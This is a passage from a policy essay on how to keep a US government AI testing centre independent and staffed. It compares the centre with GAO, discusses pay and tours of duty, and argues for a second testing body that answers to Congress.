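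GAO has the strongest protection of this kind. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Gene Dodaro completed his term in 2025, but that year a House subcommittee voted to halve GAO's budget. Job security lets a director refuse to soften findings, but the agency still needs funding to continue its work.

An earlier bipartisan Senate bill would instead have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department with a Senate-confirmed head, according to the Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan introduce legislation to mitigate extreme AI risks*. The president could still have dismissed the head, but federal law generally limits an acting official in such a post to 210 days. The centre has no comparable deadline.

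### Pay and recruitment

At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Obernolte that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that experts could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty".

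IFP bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. It thinks senior researchers would need more, which NIST can pay through special schemes. According to Congress.wiki, the Senate bill would let NIST keep hiring "critical technical experts" outside the usual process until 2035. The House bill caps how many the centre can hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because he did not yet know the right number.

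Pay is only part of the problem. A tour of duty appeals to researchers who can return to industry with published work and a good reputation, and the ban on reports takes away much of that appeal. The White House also can't easily ask AI companies' researchers to serve while it removes one of them for having worked at Anthropic. Short tours may also make researchers hesitate to offend a developer they expect to rejoin in two years, so the centre would need permanent staff to make the most sensitive judgements and clear rules on who may test a former employer's models.

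### Spreading the work

Governments can give each function to a different body or give the same function to several. Ministers did the first when they broke up the Audit Commission, so if one body struggled, no other was doing its job. The June 2026 executive order similarly gave hacking tests to the security agencies and left other dangers with the centre.

Having two bodies perform the same function is safer than relying on one, though critics in 1995 would have called it duplication. The centre and UK AISI both tested o1, and when the centre stopped reporting on American models, UK AISI and METR were already publishing their own findings. For a function as important as testing frontier models, the cost of a second team is small compared with the harm if the only team stops reporting.

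The second body should answer to someone outside the White House. If the White House controls the centre and the NSA, it can silence both with one instruction. The FRONTIER Act would give GAO, which works for Congress, a modest role in watching the auditors. Congress could also let GAO's technical staff read the centre's unpublished evaluations and brief committees in private. GAO would need more people for that work, but House appropriators want to cut its budget.
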